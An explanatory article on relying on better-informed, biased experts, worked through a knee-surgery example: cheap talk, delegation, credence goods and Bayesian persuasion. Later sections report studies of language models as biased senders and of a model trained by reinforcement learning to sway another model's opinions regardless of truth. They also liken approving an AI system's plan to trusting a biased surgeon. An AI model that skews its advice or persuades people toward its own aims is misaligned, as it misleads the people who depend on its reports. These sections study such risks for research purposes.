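# Relying on better-informed experts whose interests may differ from yours

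## The decision maker, the expert and the three families of models

A patient with a painful knee consults a surgeon, who examines the joint, studies the scans and recommends an operation. He earns a fee for every operation he performs. The patient must decide whether to agree, but she cannot judge how worn the joint is or how much surgery would help. Even if she has the operation and the pain goes away, she will not know whether a few months of physiotherapy would have done the same.

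Since the early 1970s, economists have studied how far a person who must decide can rely on someone who knows more than she does and wants something a little different. They also study how the answer changes with the arrangement between the two, such as whether she only listens to him or lets him decide. The two could also be a car owner and a mechanic, or a minister and a policy adviser. For surgeons, there is at least a hint that the worry about relying on such experts has a basis. *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods* (Chiu and Karni, 2020) cites Domenighetti's 1993 finding that people in the Swiss canton of Ticino have, on average, a third more operations than doctors and their relatives do. Doctors may be healthier than other people, or less keen on surgery, so the gap does not measure unnecessary operations, but it is in the direction one would expect if patients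 who know less end up with more surgery.

The *principal* is the less-informed party whose interests the decision is meant to serve, here the patient ("she"). The *expert* is the better-informed party who advises, proposes or acts, here the surgeon ("he"); many papers call him the agent or the sender. The *state* is the fact that determines the best action, here the condition of the knee, which he knows and she does not. The *action* is whatever is finally done, from leaving the knee alone to replacing it. The expert's *bias* is the distance between the action he wants and the action she would want if she knew the state. The surgeon's bias in this sense comes from his fee and is possible even if he sees the facts perfectly, whereas in everyday speech a biased person often has a distorted view of them.

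### A numerical example

The extent of treatment ranges from 0, meaning no treatment, to 1, the most extensive operation any knee could need. The state, θ, is the extent of treatment that would be best for the patient. Before anyone advises her, she knows only that θ is between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The width of that range, here 1, measures the *knowledge gap* between her and the expert.

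The patient's *loss* is the squared distance between the action y and her ideal θ, or (y − θ)². The surgeon's ideal is the state θ plus his bias b, so his loss is (y − θ − b)². If b is 0.1 and the knee's state θ is 0.3, the patient wants 0.3 and the surgeon wants 0.4. Because the distance is squared, doubling it quadruples the loss. An action of 0.5 is twice as far from her ideal as from his, so her loss is 0.04 and his is 0.01.

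*Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2024) calls this the uniform–quadratic–constant setting and notes that much of the literature on delegation uses it. It is attractive mostly because it is convenient, since with squared losses the best action is always the average of the states that remain possible. But it also assumes that how much surgery the surgeon wants depends on the patient's condition, and that he always wants somewhat more than she would, by the same amount b. It further assumes that the patient knows b, which is demanding.

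Suppose now that she has no expert at all and must choose y by herself. Her expected loss is the average of (y − θ)² over all the values that θ could take:

∫₀¹ (y − θ)² dθ = y² − y + 1/3 = (y − 1/2)² + 1/12

The first term on the right is zero when y = 1/2, and the second does not depend on her choice. So she chooses the middle of the scale and expects to lose 1/12, or about 0.083. An arrangement with the surgeon helps her only if it brings her expected loss below 1/12.

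The patient's ignorance hurts the surgeon too. When she picks 1/2 without advice, his expected loss is 1/12 + 0.01, or about 0.093. If she knew the state and chose her own favourite action, it would miss his ideal by 0.1 every time and he would lose only 0.01. He would much rather have a fully informed patient than an ignorant one, which gives him some reason to tell her what he knows.

But she would have to believe him. Suppose she plans to do whatever he recommends. If her knee calls for 0.3, he recommends his ideal, 0.4. She knows his bias, so she would do better to subtract 0.1 from whatever he says. But if he expects her to do that, he does better to say 0.5. An *equilibrium* is a pair of strategies, one for each party, in which neither would gain by changing only their own. It is not an equilibrium for him to name his ideal and her to follow it, because she would gain by discounting,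 or for him to name his ideal and her to subtract 0.1, because he would gain by exaggerating.

One way to stop the spiral is *commitment*, the ability to bind oneself in advance to a rule even when breaking it later would be to one's advantage. If the patient could bind herself to follow the recommendation, the surgeon would say 0.4 and have no reason to give a higher number. She could work out from his 0.4 that her knee called for 0.3 and would want to act on that, but the rule works only because she can't. Patients have little power to commit, since they can usually withdraw consent until the anaesthetic takes effect. A hospital that puts in writing which operations its surgeons may perform without a second signature has rather more. Much of the disagreement between models of expert advice comes from different assumptions about who can commit to what.

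### Hidden information and hidden action

The patient does not know whether she needs the operation, or whether the surgeon will take proper care over it once she is unconscious. Kenneth Arrow gave these two kinds of ignorance the names economists still use, hidden information and hidden action. *The Economics of Agency* (Arrow 1984) describes a hidden-action problem as one in which the agent does something the principal cannot observe, typically exerting more or less effort, and chance also affects the result. Without chance, the principal could infer the agent's effort from the outcome. In a hidden-information problem, the agent has observed something the principal has not. The principal may see what the agent does and still be unable to tell whether it was the right thing to do.

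Arrow's example of hidden action is fire insurance, which makes the owner less careful in ways the insurer cannot observe. His example of hidden information is a central planner who does not know how much each factory could produce, while the factories have reason to understate it because a lower target is easier to meet. The older names for the two, moral hazard and adverse selection, come from the insurance trade, and Arrow thought they fitted only special cases. He classed the physician's case as hidden action because a patient cannot check whether her doctor is as diligent as he could be. That is a fair description of surgery, but the patient sees the recommendation that comes before it and still cannot judge whether it is right. Hidden information of this sort is the main subject from here on.

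The distinction matters because the standard remedy for hidden action is to tie the agent's pay to results. Ross (1973) gave an early statement of the general agency problem, in which the principal sets a fee that depends on the result, and the agent then picks an act with an uncertain payoff. Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, worked out when imperfect information about the agent's conduct would improve on a contract based on results alone. If the agent does not mind risk, the solution is simple. He keeps the whole outcome and pays the principal a fixed sum, as a tenant farmer pays a fixed rent, so what she receives no longer depends on actions she cannot see.

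Arrow called the relation between physician and patient an almost perfect example of agency, but pointed out that the physician's fee does not depend on how the patient fares. Malpractice liability links the two to some extent, but it requires special evidence and does not cover ordinary slackness. Arrow's reasons were that a contract with many contingencies is hard to write, understand and verify, and that professionals are honest in good part because of the ethics they absorb in training and the reputation they stand to lose. Models of advice and delegation therefore tend to rule out payment by results. In *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008), for instance, the principal cannot commit to any payment that depends on what happens.

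Hidden action and hidden information can also occur together. Ball and Gao study an expert who at first knows no more about the state than the principal does and decides, unobserved, how much effort to put into learning it. His effort is a hidden action, and what he learns is hidden information.

### Three families of models

In **delegation** models, the principal lets the expert act but limits what he may do, whereas older agency theory had her influence him through pay. Ball and Gao credit the problem to Bengt Holmström, who posed it in 1977. The principal announces a *delegation set*, the actions the expert may choose from, and the expert, who knows the state, picks the one he likes best. A wider set uses more of his knowledge but gives his bias more room. A narrower set does the reverse, and if it permits only one action, the principal is again deciding alone. In the knee example, the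 patient might consent before the examination to anything up to 0.7 on the scale. The model assumes that she can commit to this, so she can't change her mind when she learns something about her knee from his choice.

**Cheap talk.** Most patients listen to advice and then make the decision themselves. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) provides the model for this case. The expert learns the state and sends the principal a message, which she cannot verify and which has no direct effect on either party's payoff. She then takes the action that looks best to her given the message. Neither of them can commit to anything in advance. A recommendation therefore carries information only to the extent that the expert would have made a different one had the state been different. Crawford and Sobel found that in equilibrium he reports only which of several intervals the state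 lies in, and that under some further conditions the principal does better as the two parties' preferences come closer together.

**Credence goods.** In this family the expert sells both the diagnosis and the remedy. It goes back to Darby and Karni (1973), who added credence goods to Phillip Nelson's classification of goods in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, illustrate Nelson's classes with petrol, clothes and wine. Everyone knows the qualities of petrol, but a buyer has to inspect clothes before buying them and drink wine to judge it. A *credence good* is a service whose buyer cannot tell, even afterwards, whether she needed what she got. Emons (1997), in *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts*, gives the example of a garage that replaces brake shoes too early. The new ones work exactly as they would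 if the old ones had been faulty, so, as Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) remark in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, the customer may still worry after the repair is done and paid for. A patient who loses a healthy appendix is in the same position. It can also be hard to tell whether an expert did too little. A wisdom tooth can start to hurt although it was in perfect condition at the last check-up, so the pain does not prove that the dentist neglected anything.

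According to Chiu and Karni, Darby and Karni traced the problem to the customer's lack of expertise and to the fact that it is cheaper for the same person to diagnose and fix the fault, since the engine only has to be opened once. A customer can usually see that the service was sufficient, because the car runs, but not that it was necessary. Darby and Karni argued that sellers in competitive markets will persistently tend to prescribe more than is needed. They made the case without a formal model, and later economists supplied several, which do not all agree.

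The surgeon could fit any of these families, depending on the arrangement. If he diagnoses the patient but she has the operation at another hospital, he is an adviser in Crawford and Sobel's sense. He also earns no fee from the operation, so his bias may well shrink. If he both diagnoses and operates, prices and the cost of a second opinion also matter.

### Bias and error

All of this assumes that the surgeon knows the state exactly and differs from the patient only in what he wants. Surgeons also make mistakes, and a mistaken expert poses a different problem from a biased one, even when the two give the same advice.

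An honest surgeon might read every scan 0.1 too high, so that when a knee calls for 0.3, he says 0.4 in good faith. A patient who knows this can subtract 0.1 to recover the truth. She can do so indefinitely, because he is not trying to bring about a particular outcome and will not adjust his reports to her discounting. The biased surgeon also says 0.4 if he expects her to follow his recommendation, but says 0.5 if he expects her to subtract 0.1. She cannot tell the two surgeons apart from a single recommendation, only from how they respond to being discounted.

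Mistakes that vary from case to case are harder to correct because there is no fixed amount to subtract. Averaging several independent opinions helps, since honest errors tend to cancel out. It does much less to correct bias when all the surgeons are paid the same way and lean in the same direction.

Economists and statisticians have mostly studied the two problems separately. Valsecchi (2018), in *Learning from Experts*, surveys both literatures and finds their results very poorly connected. In the game-theoretic work, the expert and the listener agree on how the evidence bears on the state, and the expert chooses what to say to serve his own interests. In the work that draws on Bayesian decision theory, the expert honestly reports a probability, and the listener has to decide how much weight to give an opinion whose grounds she does not understand. Each approach assumes away the problem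 the other was designed for. Models of delegation, cheap talk and credence goods belong to the game-theoretic work, so their standard versions largely take the expert's competence for granted.

Real cases are probably mixed. A surgeon who has earned his living from operations for twenty years may sincerely believe in them, and it is hard to tell how much of that belief comes from the evidence rather than the fee. By the test above, the patient should treat him as biased if he would push harder on learning that she discounts his advice, however sincere he is.

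A person who must approve or reject an AI system's plan is in the same position as the patient when the system has more information than she does about the plan's effects and may have slightly different goals. She can read the plan, just as the patient can hear the recommendation, but she may still be unable to tell whether she would have chosen it if she had the system's information.

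## Advice that costs nothing to give

In the knee example, the patient discounts the ideal the surgeon names, and he exaggerates in response. Crawford and Sobel showed that such advice still keeps part of its value, and a short calculation gives exactly how much in the example's uniform–quadratic setting.

### Why he ends up reporting an interval

Suppose she could work out the exact state from what he says. She would then choose y = θ. But when her knee needs 0.3, he wants 0.4, and he can get it by saying what he would say if her knee needed 0.4. He has the same reason to exaggerate in every state short of the very top, so she cannot keep inferring the exact state from his words. The argument holds for any b above zero, however small.

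But the surgeon only wants to exaggerate up to a point. If he thinks the best amount of surgery is 0.4, he would rather the patient have 0.3 than 0.9. When the patient will choose only among a few widely spaced amounts, exaggerating would lead to much more surgery instead of slightly more, which the surgeon often doesn't want. He can therefore give honest advice if it is coarse, even when he would exaggerate precise advice.

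Suppose his messages lead her to one of two actions, y₁ or the higher y₂. He prefers whichever is closer to his ideal, θ + b, so he wants y₂ if θ + b is above the halfway point between them and y₁ if it is below. He therefore steers her to y₁ in every state below a single cut-off and to y₂ in every state above it. With more actions there are more cut-offs, but she still learns only which interval the state lies in. How he words his advice makes no difference if each wording leads her to the same action.

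Neighbouring actions must be at least 2b apart. At the cut-off t, the expert is indifferent between the two actions, so his ideal, t + b, lies exactly halfway between them. The decision-maker takes the lower action when she believes the state is at most t, so that action is no higher than t and at least b below his ideal. The upper action is the same distance above it. Only a limited number of actions this far apart fit between 0 and 1.

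### How long the intervals are

Let there be N intervals, and let ℓⱼ be the length of the j-th from the bottom. When the patient hears which interval the state is in, she chooses its midpoint. At the boundary between one interval and the next, the surgeon has to be indifferent between the two midpoints. If he preferred the upper one there, he would still prefer it for a knee just below the boundary, and would report the wrong interval. The lower midpoint is ℓⱼ/2 below the boundary, the upper one is ℓⱼ₊₁/2 above it, and his ideal is b above it. Setting the two distances from his ideal equal gives

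ℓⱼ/2 + b = ℓⱼ₊₁/2 − b, and so ℓⱼ₊₁ = ℓⱼ + 4b

Each interval is 4b longer than the one before it. The surgeon's reports are most precise at the low end, where he is speaking against his own inclination. A report of severe wear has to be vague enough that the action it leads to is too drastic to tempt a surgeon looking at a moderately worn knee.

The N lengths must add up to 1, which means Nℓ₁ + 2bN(N − 1) = 1. The first interval is therefore

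ℓ₁ = [1 − 2bN(N − 1)] / N

and it has a positive length only if 2bN(N − 1) is less than 1. The largest N that meets this condition is the smallest whole number at or above −1/2 + (1/2)√(1 + 2/b).

Her loss follows from the lengths. The state falls in an interval of length ℓ with probability ℓ, and the average squared distance from its midpoint is then ℓ²/12, so her expected loss is the sum of all the ℓ³/12. Because the lengths are evenly spaced around 1/N, the sum simplifies to

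1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3

The first term is what she would lose if the N intervals were equally long. The second is the extra loss because they are unequal.

With b = 0.1, the formula for the largest number of intervals gives 1.79, which rounds up to 2. The first interval has length (1 − 0.4)/2 = 0.3, so the surgeon reports that the state is in either [0, 0.3] or [0.3, 1], and the patient chooses 0.15 or 0.65 accordingly. When the state is exactly 0.3, his ideal choice is 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both of hers, so he is indifferent between the two reports. Her expected loss is 1/48 + 0.01, or about 0.031, compared with 0.083 without an adviser. This is the best equilibrium for her if she keeps the decision and he can only talk, though she could also hand the decision to him.

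The expert's own loss is the decision-maker's plus b², or about 0.041, compared with 0.01 if she knew the state. His temptation to exaggerate therefore hurts him too, but he can't remove it by promising not to exaggerate.

| Bias b | Most intervals possible | Boundaries between them | Her expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.023, 0.086, 0.189, 0.331, 0.514, 0.737 | 0.003 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.01, 0.18, 0.51 | 0.013 |
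| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.031 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.061 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0.083 |

Even a small bias makes the surgeon's advice surprisingly imprecise. With a bias of b = 0.01, he wants only slightly more surgery than the patient does, yet he cannot credibly distinguish a knee at 0.75 from one at 1. For small b, her loss is roughly b/3.

Advice conveys no information when b is 1/4 or more. Two intervals require b < 1/4, and at b = 1/4 the lower one has shrunk to a single point. A surgeon who sees a perfectly healthy knee then wants 0.25, which is equally far from the 0.5 the patient would choose in ignorance and the 0 she would choose if she knew. With any larger bias, he strictly prefers her to choose in ignorance even when the knee is healthy, so he would never want to send the low message.

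### Other equilibria of the same game

There is always a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the patient learns nothing, even when b is zero. If she ignores the expert, he may as well talk at random, and if he talks at random, she is right to ignore him. Babbling is the case with one interval, and there is one equilibrium for each number of intervals from one up to the maximum. With b = 0.04, the patient might therefore hear four grades of wear, or three, or two. Crawford and Sobel favoured the equilibrium with the most intervals because, before the expert learns the state, both parties expect to do better in it.

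*Strategic Information Transmission: A Survey of Experiments and Theoretical Foundations* (Blume, Lai and Lim, 2017) describes later attempts to choose among these equilibria by logic. A criterion due to Chen, Kartik and Sobel discards an equilibrium if the expert who has seen the lowest state would rather reveal it. Under babbling with b = 0.1, a surgeon who sees a healthy knee wants 0.1 and gets 0.5. He would rather the patient knew the truth and chose 0, so the criterion discards babbling. With two intervals he gets 0.15, which he prefers to 0, so that equilibrium survives.

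According to Blume, Lai and Lim, a stricter test due to Joseph Farrell rejects every equilibrium of a Crawford–Sobel game in which some communication is possible. Suppose the surgeon departs from the two-interval equilibrium and says "this knee calls for at least 0.633". If the patient believes him, she will choose about 0.817 instead of 0.65, and the surgeons who gain from that are exactly those for whom the statement is true. She therefore has good reason to believe it, and the equilibrium breaks down. The interval result holds only if the patient ignores such statements.

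The theory predicts little about wording. Every surgeon in the top interval could tell his patient that she needs the most extensive operation possible. Nearly all of them would be lying in the ordinary sense, but a patient who understood the habit would still infer the right interval and choose 0.65. People can develop such understandings from nothing when they have no reason to mislead each other. In an experiment by Blume, DeJong, Kim and Sprinkle that the survey describes, six senders and six receivers with identical interests had two messages, A and B, with no prior meaning. Pairs communicated the state correctly 48% of the time in the first round, about what guessing would give, and 95% of the time in the twentieth.

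An unreliable channel can even improve communication. In Roger Myerson's example, the sender either wants the receiver to recognise his state or wants to hide it. Over a perfect channel, the second kind of sender imitates the first, so the receiver learns nothing. If the only signal is a carrier pigeon that gets lost half the time, the second kind can safely stay silent, because a missing pigeon no longer reveals his state. The receiver can then infer from a pigeon's arrival that the sender is the first kind. For the knee game with b below 1/4, Blume, Lai and Lim report that a channel that sometimes replaces the expert's message with a random one can do as well as the best possible mediator.

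### Comparing instead of rating

So far the surgeon has had only one number to report. An expert who knows several things can say something credible even if his bias is extreme. Chakraborty and Harbaugh, in *Persuasion by Cheap Talk*, study experts whose wishes do not depend on the facts, such as a salesperson who wants a sale whatever the goods are worth. If he has only one product to describe, buyers have no reason to believe what he says about its quality.

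In one example, a seller has two products. The quality of each is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and so is the value the customer puts on buying nothing, which only she knows. If the seller says nothing, she expects each product to have a quality of 1/2 and buys one with probability 1/2. If he tells her which is better, she expects that one to have a quality of 2/3 and buys it with probability 2/3, so both of them are better off. He gains nothing by calling the worse product better, since she would buy that one with probability 2/3 as well.

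The same reasoning applies to a patient with two worn knees and a surgeon who wants to do as much surgery in total as possible. If he says the left knee is worse, she plans 2/3 for the left and 1/3 for the right, instead of 1/2 for each. The total is 1 either way, so he gains nothing by lying. Her expected loss per knee drops from 1/12 to 1/18. But she still hasn't learned anything about how worn her knees are overall, and he has no credibility on that question.

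This doesn't depend on his caring equally about both knees, as Chakraborty and Harbaugh show with an argument about a rotating line. They represent all possible pairs of states as a square and cut it in two with a straight line through some interior point. The expert says which side the truth lies on. At most angles, he would gain by always naming one particular side. Turning the line through 180 degrees swaps the two sides, so an advantage in naming the first becomes an equal disadvantage. Because the advantage changes smoothly, it must be zero at some angle in between, and at that angle he is willing to be truthful. In their example, a news network profits four times as much from making one political scandal look serious as from another. The audience revises its opinion only slightly when the network plays up the more profitable scandal, and a lot when it plays up the other.

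An expert can reveal more when there are more subjects to talk about. If his gains are a weighted sum of the listener's estimates, he can disclose almost everything along all dimensions but one. This result needs two strong assumptions, that the listener knows the expert's weights and that the weights don't depend on what the expert has seen. Chakraborty and Harbaugh prove that small departures from the second assumption do little harm, but they cite Levy and Razin (2007), who found that when experts' wishes do vary with the state, strong asymmetries between the dimensions can make communication break down.

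A truthful comparison never leaves a single listener worse off, but it can harm a group. In another of Chakraborty and Harbaugh's examples, a defence lawyer tells a jury either that the client is probably innocent or that he is a decent person who doesn't deserve punishment. Each argument wins over some jurors and alienates others. If conviction requires unanimity, winning over a few jurors is enough to prevent it, so the lawyer lowers the chance of conviction whatever the facts, and all the jurors can end up worse off than if they had heard nothing.

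### Committing to a rule for what to reveal

The cheap-talk expert decides what to say after he has seen the state. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) asked what he could achieve if he had to decide beforehand, in a model called *Bayesian persuasion*. Cheng and You (2025) describe the sequence in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*. The sender first commits publicly to a rule that gives the probability of each message in each state. Chance then determines the state, the rule produces a message, and the receiver updates her beliefs and acts. A hospital comes fairly close to this kind of commitment if it publishes its criteria for recommending surgery and cannot change them for individual patients.

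Suppose 30% of knees need an operation. The patient wants to make the right choice, and the surgeon wants her to have the operation either way. Without advice, she refuses and is right 70% of the time. The surgeon does best by recommending surgery for every knee that needs it and for three in seven of those that don't, which is 30% + 30% = 60% of patients. A patient who hears this recommendation knows she has exactly a 50% chance of needing the operation, so she has no reason to refuse. A patient who is advised against surgery knows she doesn't need it. Patients who follow the advice are therefore right in half of the 60% and all of the remaining 40%, which comes to 70%, the same as without a surgeon.

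The surgeon has operated on twice as many patients as needed it without telling a lie, and the patient has gained nothing. His rule works only because he cannot abandon it. If he could, he would always recommend surgery on seeing a healthy knee, and patients who knew this would learn nothing from a recommendation and would refuse. In the general model, the only restriction on the sender is that the receiver's beliefs must average out to her initial belief. Here, patients start with a belief of 0.3 that they need surgery, and the surgeon's rule raises it to 0.5 for 60% of them and lowers it to 0 for the rest.

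Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, extend this example from one yes-or-no question to n questions, with an AI system as the sender. The receiver scores a point for every question she guesses correctly, and the sender scores a point whenever she guesses "yes". They compare the receiver's score from her prior beliefs alone with her score under a rule that is optimal for the sender. If several rules are optimal for the sender, they use the one that is best for her. Her score can rise by a factor of at most 3/2.

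The proof combines two facts. First, the sender and receiver can both score on a question only if the true answer is yes, so the more the sender scores, the less the receiver can. Second, the sender can always score a fair amount by drawing a second, imaginary state from the prior and showing the receiver both without saying which is real. Wherever at least one of them has a "yes", she thinks yes is at least as likely as no, so she can guess yes. Together these facts imply that the receiver gets at most halfway from her prior score to a perfect one. Since her prior score is at least n/2, she can improve it by a factor of at most 3/2.

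When the questions are independent, she gains nothing, as with the single knee. Links between the answers can help her, because the sender can no longer manipulate each one separately. Yachbes and Tardos constructed a case with six questions in which her score rises by a factor of 39/31, or about 1.26, so the true maximum is between that and 1.5. That maximum only limits how much a misaligned sender can help her, and he may not help at all.

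### How people behave

Real listeners and advisers depart from the equilibrium in a consistent direction. *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games* (Cai and Wang 2003, published as Cai and Wang 2006) reports an experiment in which students at the University of California, Los Angeles, played a version of the Crawford–Sobel game. For each pair, a computer drew 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 and showed the number only to the sender. The sender then chose one of the five numbers, true or not, to complete the message "the number I received is", and the receiver picked an action from 1 to 9. The receiver's payoff was highest when the action matched the number drawn, and the sender's was highest when the action exceeded it by d. Both knew d and could look up each other's payoffs, and no two students were paired more than once.

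Cai and Wang used four values of d. At 0.5 the sender can be fully honest in equilibrium, because the states are far enough apart that exaggerating would overshoot. At 1.2 and 2 he can separate the states into two groups, and at 4 only babbling is possible. They measured how closely messages followed the truth, actions followed messages, and actions followed the truth.

| Difference d | State and message: predicted, actual | Message and action: predicted, actual | State and action: predicted, actual |
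|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00, 0.92 | 1.00, 0.97 | 1.00, 0.88 |
| 1.2 | 0.75, 0.90 | 0.87, 0.92 | 0.87, 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.50, 0.73 | 0.71, 0.79 | 0.71, 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.00, 0.39 | 0.00, 0.54 | 0.00, 0.21 |

All the correlations fall as d rises, as Crawford and Sobel would expect. But from d = 1.2 upwards, senders revealed more information, and receivers trusted the messages more, than in the most informative equilibrium. Economists call this *overcommunication*. At d = 4, where messages should have carried no information, the true value was 1 in 61% of the cases where senders sent a 1. They sent a 1 only 31 times out of 580, compared with 332 times for a 9.

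At d = 4, receivers discounted the messages, but not enough. When the message was 5, the true number averaged 3.25 and receivers' choices averaged 4.29. When it was 9, the true number averaged 5.96 and their choices averaged 6.61. A receiver who ignored every message and always picked 5 could have expected 71.59 points a round, but the actual receivers earned 65.84. Senders earned 36.89 points, compared with 29.46 in equilibrium. The senders' extra truthfulness did not protect the receivers, because they trusted the messages too much. In further sessions with milder penalties for missing the target, receivers earned about what the theory predicted at d = 4, so the size of their loss probably depends on the stakes.

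Deference to experts does not seem to be the cause. In one session Cai and Wang made senders less expert by giving them a signal that was reliable only about 90% of the time, and the results hardly changed. Inexperience is not an obvious explanation either. Thirty-two students played 31 rounds at d = 4 without moving towards equilibrium, and the receivers earned less in the last six rounds than in the first five.

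Cai and Wang tried two explanations, and both fit their data well. One is that people reason only a few steps ahead. Some senders tell the truth and some receivers believe them. A slightly more sophisticated sender expects to be believed and names the action he wants, and a receiver one step beyond that subtracts d. Cai and Wang could classify about 75% of their subjects in this way. This explains why, at d = 4, a message of 5 came from a true 1 more often than from a true 5. Many senders had just added 4 to their number. The other explanation is that people judge their opponents correctly but don't always pick the best reply. People may also dislike lying, which the standard model leaves out. Blume, Lai and Lim describe a model by Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani in which lying lowers the sender's payoff, and bigger lies lower it more. If the state has no upper limit, senders inflate every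 report, and a sophisticated listener can subtract the inflation and recover the exact truth.

Blume, Lai and Lim call overcommunication a "persistent theme" of experiments with one sender and one receiver. In *Cheap Talk Games*, Hsieh and Wang (2016) found it among Taiwanese subjects, both in the game with five states and in a simpler one with three. In *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming*, Minozzi and Woon (2016) also observed it with two competing senders whose preferences the receiver did not know, but the senders exaggerated more over time. People's honesty in a laboratory may therefore be a poor guide to the honesty of advisers with years of practice.

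### Language models as senders

In *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026), Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues gave the sender's role to eight language models. Four were ordinary instruction-tuned models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama-3.3-70B) and four reason at length before answering (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi-K3). The researchers prompted each model with the state, its bias b and both payoff formulas, and asked for one message. The state was a number between 0 and 1, as in the knee example, and b was 0, 0.01, 0.04, 0.08 or 0.12. There was no live receiver. The researchers instead used a statistical procedure, the decoder, to work out afterwards what a receiver could have inferred about the state from each model's messages.

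The benchmark scores messages by normalised mutual information. It divides the range from 0 to 1 into 20 equal bins and measures how much of the uncertainty about which bin the true value falls in is removed by the messages, from 0 for none to 1 for all. In the most informative equilibrium, the score is 0.53 at b = 0.01 and 0.18 at b = 0.12. The models averaged 0.96 and 0.82 at those values, excluding Llama-3.3-70B, which broke the required format in 16% of its answers.

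The models announced the state plus their bias rather than reporting intervals. At b = 0.01, 99.5% of reports were within 0.002 of θ + b. The surgeon does the same when he says 0.4 about a knee at 0.3, as did some of Cai and Wang's students when they added 4. A receiver who knows b can subtract it and recover the truth. The results were almost the same whether the prompt told the model to maximise its payoff or stressed honesty.

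In a further test, Hasani Balyani and colleagues told the models how many intervals the most informative equilibrium has. Gemini 3.5 Flash then stated a correct interval in 84 to 99% of its messages, GPT-5.5 in 65 to 80%, and Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi-K3 in 20 to 64%. The four ordinary models almost never did. The reasoning models may have calculated the boundaries or recalled them, since the formula is in many textbooks. To check, the researchers told the models a number two higher than the correct one, for which no equilibrium exists. Gemini 3.5 Flash ignored the false hint and gave a true equilibrium interval in 9 to 35% of its messages. The others did so in at most 2%, so it remains unclear whether they calculated the boundaries or recalled them.

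The first analysis of the hint test was badly wrong. The decoder took the first number in each message and fitted a straight line from it to the state, which works when every message is a bare number. With the hint, however, some messages read "Interval 7" and others gave a range such as 0.51 to 0.74, and the decoder put the 7 and the 0.51 on the same scale. At b = 0.01, GPT-5.5 stated the exact seven-interval partition in 80% of its messages, but the decoder found only two intervals and an information score of 0.17. After the researchers wrote a separate rule for each type of message, the score was 0.54, close to the theoretical 0.53. The percentages in the hint test come from their separate check of the message text for correct intervals, which used no statistical fitting.

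These results do not show that language models are honest advisers under a conflict of interest. The decoder learns each model's habits afterward and corrects for them, so the models could not have gained by being vague. At b = 0.12, a sender who reveals everything to such a receiver loses 0.014, compared with 0.050 for one who plays the equilibrium. Hasani Balyani and colleagues say that their results do not show what the models would do when vagueness benefits them. The models also never faced a receiver who discounted their reports and then asked again, which is how the patient could tell a biased surgeon from one who merely misreads scans.

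The bias in this game was also only a number in the prompt. A model can add 0.12 to its answer as an exercise without ever having been rewarded for getting its way, and its training in helpfulness and honesty probably makes it more likely to disclose the bias. An adviser that a company has trained to sell would have acquired its bias by being rewarded for sales. Cheng and You came closer to this case by using reinforcement learning to train a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, with a reward for moving another language model's opinion towards a chosen position. It became much more persuasive, comparable to far larger models, and the gains carried over to receivers it had not trained with. They measured how far opinions moved, not how truthful the arguments were, so the two experiments don't contradict each other. But a model trained that way has no stated b, so users may not know how much bias to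 subtract from its advice.

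## Handing the decision to the expert, with or without limits

With a bias of 0.1, the patient expects to lose about 0.031 if she listens to the surgeon and then decides herself. If she instead lets him decide, he chooses his own ideal, θ + 0.1, for every knee. She then gets 0.1 more surgery than she wants each time and loses b² = 0.01, less than a third of what she loses by listening. The surgeon also gains, because his expected loss falls from 0.041 when he can only advise to zero.

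Dessein (2002) showed in *Authority and Communication in Organizations* that a principal prefers to hand over control as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to her uncertainty. An expert who decides uses all he knows, but his bias b shifts every action away from the one she would prefer. If he only advises, she corrects for his bias, so her actions are right on average, but they are based on a vague report.

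When the expert's bias b is small, the decision-maker loses far more from vague advice than from letting the expert decide. Her loss is roughly b/3 if she listens to the advice and b² if she hands over the decision. With b = 0.01, she typically misses her ideal by about 0.06 if she listens and by 0.01 if she hands over.

In this example, informative talk never beats full delegation. The second term of the loss from talk, b²(N² − 1)/3, is at least b², the loss from full delegation, when there are two or more intervals. Once b reaches 1/4, the surgeon's advice is worthless, but she still does better to let him decide than to choose 1/2 in ignorance, as long as b² is below 1/12 (b below about 0.289). This limit on b scales with the width of the range of possible states.

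The patient could also hand the decision to someone whose wishes lie between hers and the surgeon's. Dessein identified cases in which such an intermediary is the best choice. Suppose the surgeon's bias is 0.27, and a family doctor with a bias of 0.135 hears his advice and decides. The two doctors' biases differ by only 0.135, so the surgeon can credibly report one of two intervals. The patient's loss is 1/48 + 0.135² from the vague report plus 0.135² from the family doctor's own bias, or about 0.057. Her loss would be 0.073 if she delegated fully to the surgeon and 0.083 if she decided alone. Dessein also found that keeping a right to veto the expert's choice typically makes the principal worse off, unless the conflict is extreme.

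### The best upper limit

Full discretion lets the surgeon choose actions that no patient has a reason to allow. When θ is above 0.9, the surgeon's ideal action is above 1, which is more than any knee could need. Forbidding actions above 1 lowers the patient's loss to b² − (2/3)b³, or about 0.0093, and a limit somewhat below 1 lowers it further.

Suppose she forbids everything above a cap c. The surgeon chooses θ + b when that is allowed and c when it is not. The cap therefore binds in states above c − b, and her expected loss is

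b²(c − b) + ∫ (c − θ)² dθ, with θ running from c − b to 1,

which equals b²(c − b) + b³/3 + (1 − c)³/3. The derivative with respect to c is b² − (1 − c)², and it is zero at c = 1 − b. Her loss at that cap is

b² − (4/3)b³

With b = 0.1, the cap is 0.9 and her loss is about 0.0087. The cap limits his choice when her knee is between 0.8 and 1, and 0.9 is what she would choose if she knew only that her knee was in that range. For milder knees, the arrangement still works only if she is bound not to correct his choice.

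| Bias b | Listening | Full discretion | Best cap | Loss with the best cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
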